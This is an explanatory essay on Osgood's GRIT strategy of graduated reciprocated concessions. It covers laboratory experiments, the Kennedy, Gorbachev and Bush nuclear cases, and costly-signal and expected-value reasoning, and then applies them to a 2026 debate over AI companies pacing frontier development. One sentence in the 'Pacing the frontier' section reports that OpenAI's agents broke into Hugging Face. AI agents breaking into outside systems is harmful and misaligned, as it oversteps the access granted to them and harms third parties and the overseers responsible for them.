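5. Keep enough forces to retaliate against a nuclear attack and resist a conventional one.
6. Continue for a considerable time even without an answer.
7. If the rival answers, take a somewhat larger step, and vary the kind of step and where it happens.

If the rival made a hostile move in the meantime, Osgood wanted a "measured response". Russia Matters, a Harvard project on relations with Russia, explains that the response should show that the new policy isn't a sign of weakness, without ruling out further progress.

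GRIT resembles tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Two such players can get stuck trading retaliation, because neither will cooperate until the other does. A government that follows GRIT would break the deadlock with a new concession.

In bargaining, neither side moves until both accept the terms, so a dispute over details can block everything, as the dispute over the number of inspections did in 1963. GRIT lets one side move first without agreed terms. It differs from appeasement, in which a threatened state gives a rival what it demands in the hope of satisfying it. Under GRIT the initiator chooses the concession, keeps its means of retaliation and takes larger steps only if the rival reciprocates. GRIT also differs from unilateral disarmament. *Unilateral initiatives*,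 an essay on the strategy, stipulates that no step should be so large that the rival could not reciprocate.

### Laboratory tests

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, and his colleagues tested parts of GRIT with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each participant played against a simulated opponent whose choices the experimenters controlled.

In an experiment published in 1981, 48 people each played 30 rounds against an opponent that cooperated in half of the first ten rounds and all of the last ten. After round ten, some players received a note that said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will." Others received a note in which the opponent promised to cooperate because both would score most that way. The rest received no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional promise worked better, especially in the last ten rounds, when players could most easily have exploited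 the opponent.

A similar experiment with 96 people varied who chose first. The conciliatory opponent announced its moves, carried them out and retaliated to some extent when exploited. As predicted, players cooperated more with this opponent than with one that cooperated half the time, even when they chose second and could safely have exploited it.

The level of retaliation also affects later cooperation. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976), 60 women threatened an opponent with a ten-point penalty. When a player imposed the penalty, the opponent retaliated with 0, 5, 10 or 20 points, then began to send honest promises of cooperation. Players who received exactly ten points in return were more cooperative at first than those who received five or 20, which supports Osgood's idea of a measured response.

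Another experiment, with 120 people, compared GRIT with a mixture of GRIT and tit-for-tat, and found that the mixture had no advantage.

These experiments show that people tend to reciprocate when someone makes a clear promise and keeps it. The results are weaker evidence about governments, because the experimenters programmed the opponents to keep every promise, and players could see each choice immediately and lose only points.

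### Kennedy, Gorbachev and Bush

**Kennedy's test pause, 1963.** On 10 June, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech, and within days Khrushchev praised it and said his country had stopped making strategic bombers. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline that month and signed the partial test ban in August. In 1964 they announced parallel cuts in the production of material for bombs. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni found in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967) that the Soviet Union answered each American gesture. Harvard's Belfer Center credits the pause with leading directly to the treaty.

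Etzioni had championed gradual steps before he studied this case, and other explanations fit the evidence. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and had reason to improve relations with the West. Neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since 1962, so the pause was a small concession. Khrushchev had also agreed to test-ban talks before Kennedy announced them in the speech, so the pause probably helped the talks but didn't start them.

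**Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–87.** The Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times. The Reagan administration conducted more than 20 tests during the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

American officials said that the Soviet Union had rushed through its tests before the moratorium, that they could not be sure of detecting small explosions, and that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones. So Washington may have refused to join because it valued testing more than Moscow did, whether or not Gorbachev was sincere. Gorbachev also repeatedly offered the same step, although Osgood had recommended varying the steps.

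The moratorium did influence people outside the White House. In 1986 the Soviet Union let American scientists set up seismographs near its main test site, and the House of Representatives voted to restrict American tests, though it dropped the demand before the Reykjavik summit that October. The two governments opened new talks on testing in late 1987, but by then they were also close to a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, so it is hard to separate the moratorium's effect from that of improving relations.

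Under the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union withdrew thousands of nuclear weapons without a treaty. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev agreed eight days later.

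These were the fastest and largest reciprocated steps of the nuclear age, but conditions were unusually favourable. A failed coup in August had made both governments worry about who controlled Soviet warheads, many of the American weapons had lost their purpose when the Warsaw Pact dissolved, and Gorbachev needed little persuasion. The initiatives included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

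### Costly signals

Osgood explained GRIT psychologically, as a way to reduce fear. In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd explained reassurance in terms of information. A government does not know whether its rival would keep an agreement or exploit one. A concession reassures it only if a rival that planned to exploit an agreement would have been unlikely to make that concession.

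Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is trustworthy. If a trustworthy rival would take a certain step 80 per cent of the time and an untrustworthy one 20 per cent, seeing the step raises the government's estimate to 73 per cent. If the step requires so little sacrifice that both would take it 80 per cent of the time, the estimate stays at 40 per cent.

Kydd applied this reasoning to the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev accepted a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. He also withdrew from Afghanistan and promised in 1988 to cut his forces by half a million troops. An expansionist leader would probably have refused these steps, and Western governments gradually changed their minds about him. His nuclear test moratorium was easier to dismiss because an expansionist could have declared one without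 giving up much.

Osgood wanted first steps small enough to be safe, but a small step that a deceiver would also take proves little about intentions. A government has to give up enough to be believed while remaining able to defend itself if the rival takes advantage.

### When a first step pays

Suppose a unilateral step leaves the side taking it 2 units worse off if the rival ignores it and 6 units better off if the rival reciprocates. If the rival reciprocates with probability p, the step's expected value is 6p − 2(1 − p), so the step is worthwhile when p is above 0.25.

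With a step a quarter of the size, the government would lose 0.5 if its rival did not reciprocate and gain 1.5 if it did. The possible loss is smaller, but the break-even chance of reciprocation is still one in four. A small first step is easier to justify if reciprocation leads to further exchanges. If reciprocation of the full-sized step reliably led to a second exchange worth another 6, the total gain would be 12 and the break-even chance would fall to 14 per cent.

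The calculation also shows why Osgood's sixth rule is demanding. Suppose a government sees an even chance that its rival is willing to cooperate, and that a willing rival would answer any one step 60 per cent of the time. The chance of an answer is then 30 per cent, which is enough to justify a first step. If the rival does not answer, the chance for the next step falls to 17 per cent, and on these numbers the government should stop. Osgood favoured continuing because he thought persistence would persuade the rival and so raise the chance of an answer.

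In a winner-takes-all race, a pause needs a higher chance of reciprocation to be justified. If an ignored pause also made a country 4 percentage points more likely to lose a prize worth 100, its expected loss would be 6 instead of 2, and the chance of reciprocation would have to be at least one in two. At 10 points, it would have to be at least two in three. Smaller steps help here only if they reduce the danger of losing the race more than proportionally, for example because the leader would keep its lead after a two-week delay but not after a six-month one.

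### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then develop faster than people could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

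Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that more than 1,200 people had signed the open letter by the next day. The total has since reached 1,386. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, estimates that about 4 per cent of staff at the companies he counted had signed, and a much higher share of the best-known staff.

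The signatories asked for the option to slow down, but none of their companies gave anything up. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. He did not wait for competitors, but he asked governments to make them match it. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The exchange came close to Osgood's pattern, since one company announced a step and a rival promised to match it, but giving evaluators access doesn't slow development.

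Within nine hours of Amodei's essay, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its general direction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their campaign was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies that helped write them.

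Anthropic took a step of this kind in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes two measures, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) summarises them. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones.

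In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much delay these measures would cause. The delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone it by about two months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

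Company safety policies have moved away from promises to stop unilaterally. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In early 2026 the company dropped its promise to do so regardless of what competitors did. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

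### Arguments for reciprocated steps in AI

Lifland makes the published argument closest to GRIT between states. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume the work only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. As in Osgood's GRIT, the first step is announced and reversible, but Osgood wanted to begin with steps much smaller than a full pause.

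The forum essay *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that AI companies lengthen the time between their major releases in small steps, which all of them could reverse if one defected. It compares this to New START, which gave the United States and Russia seven years to reach its main limits.

*Pause from behind* argues that, under certain conditions, the company or country that is behind should stop first and prove it to the leader. The leader would no longer have to fear being overtaken and could be more careful.

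A formal model suggests different roles for the leader and the laggard. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to flat out. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently. In the cooperative equilibrium, the leader stops at a chosen distance and the laggard keeps racing until it catches up. The laggard adds no danger, because only the most advanced model creates risk. *Pause from behind* assumes instead that the laggard's pursuit makes the leader hurry.

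The firms don't need to care about anyone else for this to work. Suppose profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both raced, but safety research advances at half racing speed, so keeping pace with it would limit growth to 10 per cent. Two evenly matched firms would then both prefer pacing if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 10 per cent a year.

But firms might still race. Of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, and only pacing is when the danger is high. In between, a firm will do whichever it expects its rival to do. GRIT would be most useful in this middle range, because a public first step could change what each firm expects. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models for longer, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

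### Seeing, reversing and answering a slowdown

The Soviet Union could check Kennedy's testing pause by looking for fallout. A slowdown in AI is much harder to see. A rival can tell that a release is late but not why, even with satellite images of data centres. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replies that a fake pause would probably prompt a whistleblower. Evaluators inside the company could better judge whether a pause was real, but Beijing may not trust evaluators let in by an American company.

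A company that slows down keeps its chips, staff and saved models, and can restart training at once. But it can't recover the lost time, which is what matters most in a close race. By contrast, the United States could have resumed atmospheric tests in 1963 with its arsenal intact. Applied to AI, Osgood's fifth rule would require that a company be able to catch up after an unanswered pause. That may not be possible if its rival is already using its own AI to speed up research.

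Kennedy needed only one government to reciprocate, whereas an AI company needs several rivals to do so, including Chinese ones. If there are four rivals and each would independently reciprocate with a probability of 70 per cent, the chance that all of them do is 24 per cent, just below the threshold in the basic calculation. Partial reciprocation is worth something, but a single company that carries on can set the pace for everyone. Amodei also warns that some kinds of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and would need government support. GRIT avoids part of that problem, because each company acts separately and in public.

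The governments could reciprocate more simply, but Berkowitz sees no comparable movement in China, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Chinese officials have some reason for suspicion, since a freeze at today's levels would preserve the American lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) similarly points out that the company calling for a slowdown is the one winning the race. The policy institute IFP recommends that Washington and Beijing use their new dialogue to write guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them, which would give both governments something specific to respond to.

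The United States could also show restraint by promising not to use advanced AI to threaten other countries' survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers whether costly signals could make such promises credible and finds two difficulties. A sacrifice that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made overwhelmingly powerful, so an aggressive government could make it, wait and then break its word. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and power may change existing ones. Both problems are worst when a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage.

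### The case against stopping alone

The main objection to a company stopping alone is that its competitors would continue, so its decision would change only who reached superintelligence first. Roger Dearnaley gives a hypothetical example in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. If things go well 80 per cent of the time when a careful company leads, and 60 per cent when someone else does, the careful company makes matters worse by stopping.

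The conclusion changes if stopping might persuade others. If a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent, stopping first is the better choice when the chance of persuading everyone exceeds 57 per cent. A company facing several rivals would find that hard to achieve. The argument also depends on the company being right that it is more careful than its rivals.

A company that stops would lose influence too. Amodei's strategy is to show that careful development is possible, so that competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He thinks this works best for a leading company. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause were premature, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that Anthropic's lead also makes everyone else race faster, and that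 by Amodei's account a company can set an example from second place.

Financial pressure makes it harder for an AI company to stop unilaterally. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and its investors expect growth. If it stopped, customers who need the best model would move to a competitor, leaving it less money to spend on safety.

Many Americans who oppose a pause are worried mainly about China. *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes the American Enterprise Institute's claim that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Amodei would limit any slowdown to the size of the American lead, warning that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than that. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an argument that a country that stops and then discovers its rival has secretly built superintelligence can't retaliate by building its own, because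 it has already lost.

These objections are strongest against a permanent or open-ended stop by one company, and weaker against a short pause by a government that has said when it would resume, because the loss is limited. But the size of its lead also limits how long such a government could wait for a response. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China did not slow down, a two-month pause would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead, and waiting as long as Gorbachev did for an answer, more than 18 months, would use up all of it.
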